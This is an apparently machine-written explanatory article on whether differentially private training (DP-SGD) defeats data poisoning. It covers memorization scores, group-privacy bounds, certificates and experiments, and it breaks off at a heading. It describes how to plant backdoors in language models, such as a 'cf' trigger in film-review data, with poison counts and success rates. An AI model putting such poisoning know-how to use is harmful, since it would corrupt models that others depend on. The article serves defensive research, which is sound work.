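# Differentially private training as a test of whether poisoned data is memorized

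## What are data poisoning, memorization and differentially private training?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker plants altered examples, usually a small fraction of the training set, and the trained model then makes mistakes that serve the attacker. Attackers often have the opportunity because developers build many training sets from the open web and from anonymous contributors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this practice with the rest of computer security, which tries to keep outsiders away from the system.

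Differentially private training was developed to protect the people whose records are in the training set. It limits how much any one record can change the model, which also offers a way to test how poisoning works. If a poisoned example does its damage because the network memorizes it, as it might memorize one odd photograph, the limit should disable the poison. The limit should have less effect if the poisoned examples instead teach the network a pattern they all share, because no single example then matters much.

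### How a model learns from one example

A training example, or record, is an input together with a label, such as an email marked "spam" or a photograph marked "dog". A neural network turns inputs into labels using a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. The loss on an example measures how wrong the network is about it. The loss is close to zero when the network confidently gives the right label and large when it confidently gives a wrong one.

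The gradient of that loss has one entry for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Together, the entries form a vector with a direction and a length. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to reduce the loss. The length measures how strongly the example affects that update. It is usually short for an example the network already gets right and long for one it gets badly wrong.

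The usual training method, mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), picks a few examples at random, averages their gradients, moves the parameters a small step against the average, and repeats this many thousands of times. Ordinary SGD does not check where an example came from. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who cannot directly change the parameters or the training code. The attacker can still influence training by planting examples, because their gradients are included in the average like any others.

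### Two kinds of poison

The poisoning attacks relevant here leave a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, unlike attacks that aim only to make the model worse overall.

A targeted poison is a training example planted to make the model misclassify one chosen input. The simplest method is to put the chosen input itself in the training set with the wrong label. The network fits that label along with all the others, so it misclassifies the input. This requires control over the labels, which an attacker may not have. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack that doesn't need it.

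Their main experiment used a classifier that tells dogs from fish, with 900 training photographs of each. Suppose the attacker wants one particular photograph of a fish, the target t, to come out as "dog". The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, b, and searches for an altered image x that makes the following sum small:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal description of the image in its last layer before the output, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The right-hand term keeps the altered image looking like the dog, so that an honest human labeller will mark it "dog". The left-hand term moves its internal description close to that of the fish. When the network trains on the altered image, the boundary between the classes has to shift to put this image on the dog side, and the target fish, which lies next to it, ends up on the dog side too.

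Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different target and a single poisoned image, and it always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%, while accuracy on other photographs fell by only 0.2% on average. The conditions favoured the attacker because only the network's last layer was retrained, and its 2,048 trainable weights were enough to fit all 1,801 training images whatever their labels. When the researchers retrained all the layers of a different network, one poison was no longer enough. Retraining changed the early layers so that the network represented the poisoned image like others of its own class and no longer like the target. Even with 50 poisons for each target, the attack then succeeded at most 60% of the time. *MetaPoison* (2020) later presented a targeted attack that works on networks trained from scratch.

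A trigger backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from many training examples sharing a marker, the trigger, and then shows on new inputs that contain it. The main division in Goldblum and colleagues' survey is between targeted poisons, which require interference only during training, and backdoors, whose user must also get the trigger into a later input.

The meaningless token "cf" is a common trigger in text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used it against models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model gave a test sentence mocking a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% chance of being positive, and a 100% chance when "cf" was inserted. They planted this behaviour in the weights of a model that others would download and train further, not only in training data. They chose rare tokens because a common word would set off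 the backdoor in ordinary text, where someone would notice, and later training would tend to overwrite its effect.

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, planted the same token, "cf", through the training data alone. They used Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, and SST-2, a standard collection of 67,349 labelled extracts from film reviews. They inserted "cf" at a random place in some of the records and gave those records the label the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. They measured it on test reviews with "cf" added. With 673 poisoned records, the rate was 99.95%, and accuracy on clean reviews stayed within 0.2 percentage points of an unpoisoned model's. With 67 poisoned records, the rate was still 98.3%. With six, it averaged 19% and ranged from 2% to 34% across runs.

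### The memorization score

In ordinary speech a network has memorized something if it can give it back. That is too loose for the present purpose, because a network can also give back a label that it worked out from other examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed a stricter definition, which compares training with the example and training without it. For a training method A, a training set S and the i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorization score is

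mem(A, S, i) = Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S) − Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i)

The letter h stands for the finished model. The probabilities account for chance in training, for instance in the parameters' starting values, which makes two runs on the same data give different models.

If an ordinary photograph of a dog is labeled "dog" by 98% of models trained on it and 97% of models trained without it, the score is 0.01. Models can predict this label without memorizing it. If a photograph of a dog is mislabeled "fish" in the training set, and 95% of models trained on it answer "fish" compared with 2% of models trained without it, the score is 0.93. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

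Computing the score exactly requires a separate set of training runs without each example, which comes to millions of runs for a data set of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. They used these same models to estimate every example's score, by comparing the models trained on that example with the rest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had an estimated score of 0.3 or more. Examples with scores near zero looked typical of their class, while those with scores near one were unusual, ambiguous or plainly mislabelled.

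Feldman argues that successful training methods fit mislabelled photographs because natural data contains many rare kinds of thing, such as a bird species that appears in a single training photograph. Some of these lone examples represent a kind that will appear again, so fitting them improves the model. Others are flukes or errors. A single example is not enough to distinguish the two, so the learner does best to fit them all. In a numerical illustration with 50,000 samples, about 17% were the only one of their kind, and a method that failed to fit them would do about seven percentage points worse than the best possible method. This matters for poisoning because a lone planted example can look just like a rare but honest one, so a network tuned to fit rare cases can also fit planted ones.

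"Memorization" has several definitions. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) uses the name "label memorization" for Feldman's notion and discusses it alongside others, including exact memorization, which concerns language models. Here "memorized" refers to Feldman's score unless the text specifies another sense.

The score applies to one record at a time, so every record in a group can have a low score even when the group controls the model. If one of the 673 poisoned reviews is removed, the model will almost certainly still give it the attacker's label, because the other 672 remain in the training data. Each review's score is therefore close to zero, even though there would be no backdoor without the group.

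### Exceptions and rules

Influence, a measure related to the memorization score, helps clarify the contrast between memorizing and learning a pattern. Feldman and Zhang define a training example's influence on an input as the change in the probability of a correct answer on that input when the example is added to the training set. The memorization score is an example's influence on itself, or self-influence. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, notes that self-influence alone cannot separate a useful rare example from a useless or mislabelled one. They differ in their influence on other inputs.

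Here, an exception is a label fitted for one particular input, with little effect on other inputs. A rule is a link from a feature to a label that the model applies to inputs it has not seen. A targeted poison is meant to create an exception. In the version by Shafahi and colleagues, however, the poisoned image has a correct label, and the model misclassifies a neighbouring input, the target. The attacker therefore needs the poison to influence the target, and the poison's own memorization score does not measure that influence.

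A trigger backdoor resembles a general rule because it has to work on new inputs, but that doesn't show how the network learned it. The network might have stored a few dozen strange reviews individually and then treated any new review with "cf" as similar to them. Or it might have learned "cf" as a sign of positive sentiment, much as it learned "wonderful". Researchers have described backdoors in both ways.

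On the first account, poisoned examples are outliers, and the network fits them individually with capacity that it does not need for the real task. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, treat backdoor examples as outliers deliberately added by an attacker. Many defences rely on the same view and search for examples that do not fit in with the rest. Networks do have the spare capacity this account requires. Feldman cites an experiment in which a standard network reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet with randomly replaced labels. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network must have fitted them case by case. The experiment shows that networks can fit poisoned examples individually, but not that they do so when those examples share a trigger.

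*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a mathematical measure of spare capacity called memorization capacity. It is the largest number of separate groups of irrelevant inputs to which a classifier could assign any labels while still labeling ordinary data correctly. If one corner pixel is black in every ordinary photograph, for example, the weight on that pixel has no effect on those photographs, so an attacker who brightens the pixel in some training images can use the weight freely. Manoj and Blum describe the result as "learning two classifiers in one". Memorization capacity differs from Feldman's score because it counts whole groups of inputs, while Feldman's score concerns a single record. The second classifier in this example amounts to a rule about a pixel, so a backdoor can depend on spare capacity without the model fitting records one by one.

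The rival account is that the network learns a trigger the same way it learns any other predictive feature. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that triggers can't be distinguished from natural features without assumptions about the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They also point out that natural features can act as triggers without an attacker. With unmodified ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a photograph makes the model more likely to predict "tennis ball", and other researchers had found that deer antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images.

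Khaddaj and colleagues also define how strong a feature is. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples that have the feature and were left out of training, when exactly k training examples have it. The output could be, for instance, the probability of the label that goes with the feature. The strength of the feature at k is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of one more training example on other inputs with the same feature. This is close to a measure of rule learning, just as Feldman's score is a measure of exception learning. Their argument has a limit, however. It concerns what an observer can tell from the data set, and two things that look alike in the data could still get different treatment inside the network.

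Each account may also be right for part of the range. Waheed and colleagues describe 67 poisoned reviews as a small set of outliers and 3,367 as a subpopulation in which many records share one gradient direction, although the trigger and task are the same in both cases.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee about a training procedure, not about any one model that comes out of it. Roughly, adding, removing or replacing a single record must make little difference to the probability of any result. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets d and d′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

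Pr(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(d′) ∈ S) + δ

M stands for the whole training process, from the raw data to the finished model, and S for any property that a model could have, such as "labels this photograph as a dog". The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means that each record has less influence. If an outcome has a probability of 1% without a certain record, then, ignoring δ, including the record can raise that probability to at most 1.1% when ε is 0.1 and 2.7% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, the factor e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the formula no longer limits the probability of that outcome. The term δ allows for a small probability that the guarantee fails, preferably smaller than one divided by the number of records.

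The guarantee holds for every possible record, including one that an attacker designed, and Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who controls some or even all of the other records. It weakens for groups of records, and *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea, 2020) gives a formula for the weaker guarantee. The definition resembles Feldman's score in that both compare training with and without one record, but the score depends on a single outcome, the label of that record, whereas differential privacy restricts all outcomes.

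### One step of private training

The standard way to train a network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), in the form Abadi and colleagues gave it in 2016. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) describes it as ordinary SGD with a bound on each example's contribution and some added noise.

The bound is the clipping norm, C. The algorithm computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch and replaces it with

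g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. A gradient no longer than C stays as it is. A longer one shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. Take a batch of four examples whose gradients have lengths 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 10, and let C be 1.

| Example | Length before clipping | Share of summed lengths | Length after clipping | Share of summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4% | 0.5 | 15% |
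| 2 | 0.8 | 7% | 0.8 | 24% |
| 3 | 1 | 8% | 1 | 30% |
| 4 | 10 | 81% | 1 | 30% |
| Sum | 12.3 | | 3.3 | |

Before clipping, the fourth example accounts for 81% of the summed gradient lengths and largely determines how the model changes. After clipping, it accounts for 30%, the same as the third. (The actual step also depends on the gradients' directions, since gradients that point opposite ways cancel.) The fourth example's share falls because the algorithm clips each gradient separately. Many developers clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, and clipping the batch average is usually enough for those purposes. That would shrink all four contributions by the same factor, so the fourth would still account for 81%.

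The algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients and adds an independent random number to every entry of the sum. Each number is drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1, while a single example can shift the whole sum by a distance of at most 1. An observer would therefore have trouble telling whether any given example was in the batch. Jagielski and colleagues stress that clipping without noise carries no formal privacy guarantee.

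Finally, the algorithm divides the noisy sum by the number of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction to the result. In a batch of four, the noise in each entry then has a standard deviation of 0.25, which is probably enough to obscure the useful signal. The noise added to the sum does not grow with the batch, so in a batch of 600 the standard deviation after division is below 0.002. This is one reason private training works better with large batches.

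Every step uses up some of the privacy budget. Abadi and colleagues track the total, and much of their contribution was a tighter way of calculating it. For 10,000 steps that each use about 1% of the data, with σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001, their method gives an ε of about 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best earlier method.

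## What should private training do to a memorized poison?

The test is to train on the same poisoned data twice, once normally and once privately, and compare the attack success rates. A poison that works only because the network memorized it should fail in the private run. The test's value depends on how small ε must be to make memorization impossible and how fast the protection fades as the attacker adds records. Both follow from the definition of differential privacy.

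### The limit on one record

Write an example's memorization score as p − q, where p is the probability of its label with the example in the training set and q the probability without it. Giving the example that label is one possible outcome of training, so with δ = 0 differential privacy requires

p ≤ e^ε · q

The guarantee also holds with the two data sets swapped, and for the opposite outcome, in which the model gives the example some other label:

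1 − q ≤ e^ε · (1 − p)

Adding the two inequalities and writing m for the score p − q gives 1 + m ≤ e^ε · (1 − m), and therefore

m ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

The highest possible score is about 0.05 when ε is 0.1, 0.46 when ε is 1, 0.76 when ε is 2 and 0.999 when ε is 8. It reaches 0.5, the threshold Feldman offers as an example, when ε is about 1.1. At any smaller ε, no example can count as memorized by this standard, whatever the network, data or attacker.

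*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that the same limit holds for any measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, of how well a model fits an example. It also constructs a private procedure that reaches the limit exactly, so no argument from ε alone could lower it. A positive δ raises the limit to δ + (1 − δ)(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), a negligible change when δ is 0.00001. Earlier limits were looser. Feldman's limit, e^ε − 1 + δ, is about 1.72 at ε = 1, which rules out nothing because no score can exceed 1. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2024) derived a limit of 1 − e^(−ε), or 0.63 at ε = 1.

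Developers who train neural networks privately often choose a privacy budget (ε) between 1 and 8. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) states that differential privacy provably prevents label memorization, but this is true only for small budgets. At ε = 8, a network could memorize an example almost completely and still satisfy the guarantee, so the guarantee does not explain why a poison disappears at that budget.

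A poison usually can't score as high as these limits allow, because its label normally contradicts the rest of the data. An example can score 0.46 at ε = 1 only if models give its label 27% of the time when trained without it and 73% when trained with it. Models trained without the dog photograph mislabelled "fish" called it "fish" 2% of the time. Under private training, including the photograph can raise that to at most 5.4% at ε = 1 and 40% at ε = 3. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, so the low starting rate gives almost no protection. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) gives a version of this limit for small ε, in which the score is at most about ε · q + δ.

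Actual scores can be much lower than the limits. Ravikumar and colleagues took the 500 most memorized images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added a random half of these images to the rest of the training set, trained a network with DP-SGD, and repeated this 40 times at each of six values of ε from 1 to 50. The average score of the 500 images rose with ε but stayed well below 1 − e^(−ε). That limit is practically 1 when ε is 10 or more, so something other than the formal guarantee kept the scores low. These images were unusual but not poisoned, and an attacker might be able to design an example that comes closer to the limit.

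The two inequalities hold for every outcome of training, including what the model does with other inputs. They therefore cover attacks like the one by Shafahi and colleagues, in which the poisoned photograph is correctly labelled but causes the model to misclassify a neighbouring one. If the outcome is "the model labels the target fish as a dog", p and q are the probabilities of that mistake with and without the poison, and the same limit applies. It would also apply if a single record somehow taught the network a general rule. The guarantee depends only on how many records the attacker needs, not on whether the model learns an exception or a rule from them.

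### From one record to many

Suppose the attacker controls k records. Start from the clean data set and change those records one at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so after k changes the factor is at most

e^ε · e^ε · … · e^ε = e^(kε)

This property is called group privacy. Apart from δ, changing ten records at ε = 0.1 can change an outcome's probability by at most the same factor as changing one record at ε = 1. The δ terms also accumulate. Each additional record multiplies the earlier total by e^ε and adds another δ, so the total for k records is δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that total is 0.13 for ten records. For 13 records it is more than 1, so the guarantee no longer restricts anything.

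The next table gives the highest attack success rate that the guarantee allows. It assumes that δ = 0 and that a model trained on clean data gives the target the attacker's label 2% of the time and the correct label otherwise. The rates come from applying both inequalities once for each poisoned record.

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 5.4% | 99.97% |
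| 2 | 2.4% | 15% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 92% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These are upper bounds, and an attacker may achieve far less. But at ε = 1, a handful of poisoned records is enough to remove the provable protection.

Copies of a single example are a useful special case, because they enlarge the group without adding any pattern for the network to learn. The obvious way to limit the score of an example that appears k times is to replace ε with kε in the formula for one record. Che and colleagues show that this overstates what copies can achieve. At ε = 1, the formula would let two copies raise a label's probability from 12% to 88%, a score of 0.76. But the guarantee also has to hold for the data set with one copy. The first copy can raise the probability to 32% at most, and the second from there to 75%, a score of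 0.63. For an even number of copies the exact limit is

1 − e^(−kε/2)

with a similar formula for odd numbers. Che and colleagues prove that a procedure that publishes a noisy count of the copies reaches it. Ten copies can therefore have a score of up to 0.39 at ε = 0.1 and 0.99 at ε = 1. "Memorized" here means that removing all the copies together would change the label.

The guarantee of differential privacy weakens with every record an attacker plants, and the attacker usually decides how many to plant. The blog post *Differential privacy and data poisoning* raises this objection and answers that in some settings each additional record costs the attacker something. Its example is a set of 100 million film ratings by 500,000 Netflix users, in which everything one user submits counts as one record. The average film has about 5,000 ratings, so if 1% of the users were malicious, they could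 outweigh the honest ratings of a film, and no useful privacy budget would prevent that. Differential privacy would limit the influence of a single user who gave bad ratings to every film but one. Whether this is enough depends on how much a new account costs, and planting text on the web to be scraped costs little or nothing.

### The minimum number of poisons

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a statement about how many records an attacker must change. Their attacker knows the entire training set and the learning method, but not the random noise that the method will draw. The attacker's aim takes the form of a cost C, which is zero when the finished model does exactly what the attacker wants and larger the further it is from doing so. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimize the expected cost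 J. If D is the clean data set and D′ differs from it in at most k records, then for a non-negative cost and δ = 0,

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

The proof uses the fact that the expected value of a non-negative cost equals the integral, over all thresholds a ≥ 0, of the probability that the cost exceeds a. Whether the cost exceeds a depends only on the outcome of training, so changing one record can lower that probability by a factor of at most e^ε. The integral, and therefore the expected cost, can fall by at most the same factor, or by at most e^(kε) after k changes.

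To cut the expected cost by a factor of τ, the attacker must therefore change at least

k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

records. Suppose the cost is 1 when the model labels the target correctly and 0 when it gives the attacker's label, so that J is the probability of a correct answer. Reducing that probability a hundredfold, from 98% to just under 1%, means τ = 100 and ln τ ≈ 4.6. The attacker needs at least 5 records at ε = 1 and at least 47 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 8 the minimum is one record, which is no protection at all.

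The theorem uses only one of the two inequalities at each step. For this all-or-nothing cost, using both raises the minimum from 5 records to 8 at ε = 1, and from 47 to 72 at ε = 0.1. A positive δ helps the attacker. With δ = 0, no number of poisons can make the expected cost exactly zero unless it was zero already. With δ above zero, Ma and colleagues' second theorem does not rule out that a finite number could. For the example above, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that number is 13.

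A minimum of this kind shows only that an attack with fewer records cannot succeed. To test whether more records would be enough, Ma and colleagues attacked two private learners simpler than neural networks: logistic regression, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and ridge regression, which predicts a number. They made the learners private by adding either a random term to the function that training minimizes or noise to the finished model, rather than by using DP-SGD. The attack first selected k training items that seemed likely to affect the cost most, then adjusted their features in small steps, each in a direction that lowered the expected cost.

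The attacks worked, and they worked better when more of the data was poisoned. In an artificial data set of 317 points, with ε = 0.1, one of the attacker's goals was to move the learned parameters towards chosen values. The expected cost, half the squared distance from those values, was 3.43 when the attacker changed 10 points and 1.20 when the attacker changed them all. In a set of 310 orthopaedic patients, also with ε = 0.1, the goal was to have a cluster of ten patients with abnormal spines classified as normal, and the attack brought the cost below the level at which the model would be undecided. In a set of 1,598 red wines, with ε = 1, the goal was to have a poor wine rated as good, and changing 100 wines substantially lowered the cost.

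None of the attacks came near the limit set by the theorem. When the attacker controls all 317 points, kε is 31.7, and the theorem would allow the cost to fall below a trillionth of its clean value. Ma and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have been too weak, or that the theorem may be too pessimistic because it is based only on the privacy guarantee and not on how a particular learner works. The second explanation is surely part of the answer in the parameter experiment, because the noise scatters the finished models and no choice of poisons will make them all land on one point. When Ma and colleagues held the number of poisons at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the cost moved closer to the theoretical minimum.

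### Certificates for single predictions

Ma and colleagues' theorem concerns an average over training runs, but someone who relies on a classifier may want to know whether an attacker could have altered its prediction for a particular input by making r changes to the training data. *Enhancing the Antidote* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to use differential privacy to certify that the attacker could not have done so.

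The method begins by training many models privately on the same data, 1,000 of them for the simpler image collections and 500 for CIFAR-10. The models vote on the label of the input. From the votes, Liu and colleagues calculate a cautious lower estimate p₁ of the probability that a newly trained model would choose the leading label, and a cautious upper estimate p₂ for the runner-up. Group privacy limits how far r changes can push p₁ down and p₂ up. In the simplest case, with δ = 0, the leading label is safe as long as

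e^(−rε) · p₁ > e^(rε) · p₂, or r < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε)

If the leading label has 90% and the runner-up 5%, the certificate covers 14 changes at ε = 0.1, one at ε = 1 and none at ε = 8. It covers any change to those records, including additions, deletions and new labels, so nobody has to guess what the attack looks like.

Liu and colleagues improved on this simple version by working out group privacy for DP-SGD directly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, they reported that 52.21% of test images were both correctly classified and certified against 80 changes, compared with 27.23% for the best earlier method in their comparison.

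*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) identifies and corrects a mistake in that calculation. DP-SGD puts each record into a batch with some small probability q. With r changed records, the probability that a batch contains at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)^r. Liu and colleagues allowed for this, but not for several changed records landing in the same batch, where their clipped gradients can add up to r times the clipping norm. The error is clearest when every batch contains the whole data set, because q is then 1 and the formula gives 80 changes the same effect as one.

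With 80 changed records among 60,000 pictures, only about 1.3% of batches of 128 would contain more than one changed record. So the 52.21% figure may not be far wrong, but the published proof does not establish it. The 2026 analysis weights every possible number of changed records in a batch by its probability and numerically adds up the effect over all training steps.

Its experiments used MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. The noise multiplier was 3, the clipping norm 1 and the batch size 128, and training made eight passes through the data. At these settings, training as a whole behaves much like adding bell-curve noise once, which allows a rough estimate of how many poisons a certificate can cover. Even if 1,000 models voted unanimously, a cautious estimate of the leading label's probability would be about 99.3%. That is enough to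 certify the prediction against about 55 changed records on MNIST and about 50 on CIFAR-10, or roughly 0.1% of the training data. A prediction with 90% of the vote would be certified against fewer than 30. The privacy is also very strict, with ε for a single record around 0.15 when δ is 0.00001, by the same approximation.

Private training limits the effect of poisoned records on any input fixed in advance, including one with a trigger, but backdoors need a further step because the defender does not know what trigger the attacker will add. The 2026 method also adds noise to the input at the time of use, which certifies the prediction against small changes to that input as well. Some of the MNIST experiments allowed a change of only 0.2, measured as the distance between the original image and the altered one. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of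 1.

All these certificates cover at most dozens of records, but trigger backdoors often involve hundreds. For the 673 poisoned reviews in Waheed and colleagues' experiment, group privacy gives a factor of e^67, or about 10^29, even at ε = 0.1. The guarantee therefore cannot determine what private training does to a backdoor of that size.

### What each account predicts

For larger attacks, we have to base predictions on how DP-SGD works, and private training often protects far more than we can prove from ε. Suppose 100 poisoned examples have gradients in the same direction. Even after clipping, they can together push the model 100C in that direction, much more than noise of size σC when σ is 1 or 3. If the 100 gradients are instead all at right angles to one another, the push in each direction is at most C, and the noise can hide it.

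The two accounts of backdoors differ on which of these cases is closer to the truth. If the network stores each poisoned example separately, the useful part of each gradient should be specific to that example, and private training should suppress the examples one by one. If the network instead learns that "cf" means "positive", the gradients from all examples with "cf" strengthen the same link and add up. Real cases will fall in between, since examples that share a trigger and a label will have partly similar gradients. The prediction is therefore about how many examples the attacker needs, not just whether the attack survives.

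Copies of a single exception are a useful comparison because their gradients are identical and add up fully, even though there is no general rule to learn. If a trigger backdoor survives at about the same poison count as a copied exception, its examples reinforce one another almost as well as copies do. If the backdoor disappears at counts where the copied exception survives, its examples are acting more like separate records. Survival alone doesn't distinguish a rule from a heavily repeated exception, so the attack must also be tested on new inputs.

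| Poison | Limit from the guarantee | If the network stores each record separately | If the network learns what the records share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exception | Score of at most 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1, 0.999 at ε = 8 | Private training removes it | Private training removes it, since a single record has nothing to share |
| Several copies of one exception | For ten copies, a joint score of at most 0.39 at ε = 0.1 and 0.99 at ε = 1 | It returns as the number of copies grows, but affects only its one target | The same |
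| Hundreds of examples sharing a trigger | No effective limit, even at ε = 0.1 | The attack fails, or needs far more records than a copied exception does | The attack survives once enough examples carry the trigger, and works on new inputs |

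## Does private training stop poisons aimed at one chosen input?

A single targeted poison should be the easiest kind for private training to stop, because no other records reinforce it. Hong and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments. They wanted a defence that works against any kind of poison without having to find it first, which is a broader goal than testing for memorization.

### How the gradients of poisons differ

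Hong and colleagues first looked for a property that all poisons share. They blended a picture of a coat into each of 100 dress pictures from Fashion-MNIST, kept the label "dress", and added the results to a training set. During training, they compared the poisons' average gradient with the clean pictures' average gradient, using the ratio of their lengths and their cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

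The poisons had longer gradients than the clean pictures. The cosine similarity between the poison and clean gradients was negative, so the poisons were partly undoing what the network learned from the clean pictures. Both differences became clearer as the coat became more visible. The ratio of poison to clean gradient length was larger when the network had learned the clean data before training on the poisons, because the clean pictures then had short gradients.

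These findings led Hong and colleagues to gradient shaping, their term for any training method that limits the size of individual gradients and the differences in their direction. Such a method treats all examples alike, whereas most earlier defences tried to find and delete the poisons, which is hard when they look like ordinary examples. DP-SGD was a convenient way to test the idea because clipping limits the size of each gradient and noise obscures differences in direction. Hong and colleagues did not calculate ε, and some of their settings gave no meaningful privacy.

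Hong and colleagues report no test of DP-SGD against a backdoor trigger, in the main text or the appendices, though some later papers cite their work as evidence about backdoors. They used a trigger only in their gradient measurements, for which they put a white square in the corner of 1% of the training pictures and labelled those pictures "coat". The gradients of these pictures differed sharply from those of clean pictures at first, but the difference shrank as training went on. They took this to mean that the network had learned the square as a new feature, with little conflict with what it had already learned.

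### One poison

For the targeted tests, Hong and colleagues used the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, which alters a correctly labelled example so that the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the target. The model trained on clean data for 100 passes, then for another 50 with one poison added. The attacker knew the model's parameters and could build poisons from 100 different starting examples for each target. The attack counted as a success if any one of those poisons, used alone, made the model misclassify the target at any point during those 50 passes, so an attacker with only one try would succeed less often.

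One of the three data sets, Purchase-100, records which of 100 popular products each customer bought, and a logistic regression model sorted the customers into 100 shopping styles. The other two data sets were image collections, which used small neural networks. Without a defence, the attack succeeded against 46.58% of targets on Purchase-100 and 50% on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with DP-SGD. The last column gives the accuracy lost as a share of the accuracy without the defence.

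| Data | Setting | Attack success rate | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | C = 0.1, no noise | 9.33% | under 10% |
| Purchase-100 | C = 4, σ = 0.01 | 8.97% | under 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | C = 1, no noise | 1.33% | 4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | C = 2, σ = 0.8 | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | C = 0.1, no noise | 21% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | σ = 0.4 | 21.21% | 15% |

On the first two data sets, the defence stopped most or all of the attacks with a modest loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. With clipping alone, the network lost almost half its accuracy, so it was failing to learn unpoisoned examples too. Adding noise gave the same protection with a much smaller loss, which is odd, because noise normally reduces accuracy. Even with noise, about one target in five remained vulnerable to a single poison.

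Hong and colleagues also checked whether DP-SGD had the intended effect on gradients, using a Purchase-100 target for which the attack succeeded under ordinary training and failed under DP-SGD. Averaged over the 50 passes, the poison's gradient was 7.46 times as long as the clean gradients under ordinary training and 1.14 times as long under DP-SGD. The angle between them also varied less under DP-SGD. These results come from only one target, but they fit the explanation that the poison failed because it could no longer dominate the updates.

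A further experiment complicates that explanation. Hong and colleagues trained models in two stages and tried DP-SGD in only one of them. All the Purchase-100 runs below that use DP-SGD have C = 4 and σ = 0.01.

| Training on clean data | Training with the poison | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 46.58% |
| Ordinary | DP-SGD | 17.81% |
| DP-SGD | Ordinary | 16.67% |
| DP-SGD | DP-SGD | 8.97% |

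When DP-SGD covered only the clean stage, nothing clipped the poison's gradient or added noise to it, so the model could memorize the poison. The success rate still fell by almost two thirds, apparently because private training had made the model harder to poison afterwards. Hong and colleagues looked for the reason in a small artificial data set, where a network trained with DP-SGD made more confident predictions close to the boundary between the classes. A more confident prediction takes a larger change to overturn. A comparison between ordinary and fully private training therefore mixes the limit on what the model can learn from the poison with the resistance it gained from earlier private training on clean data.

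### Several poisons

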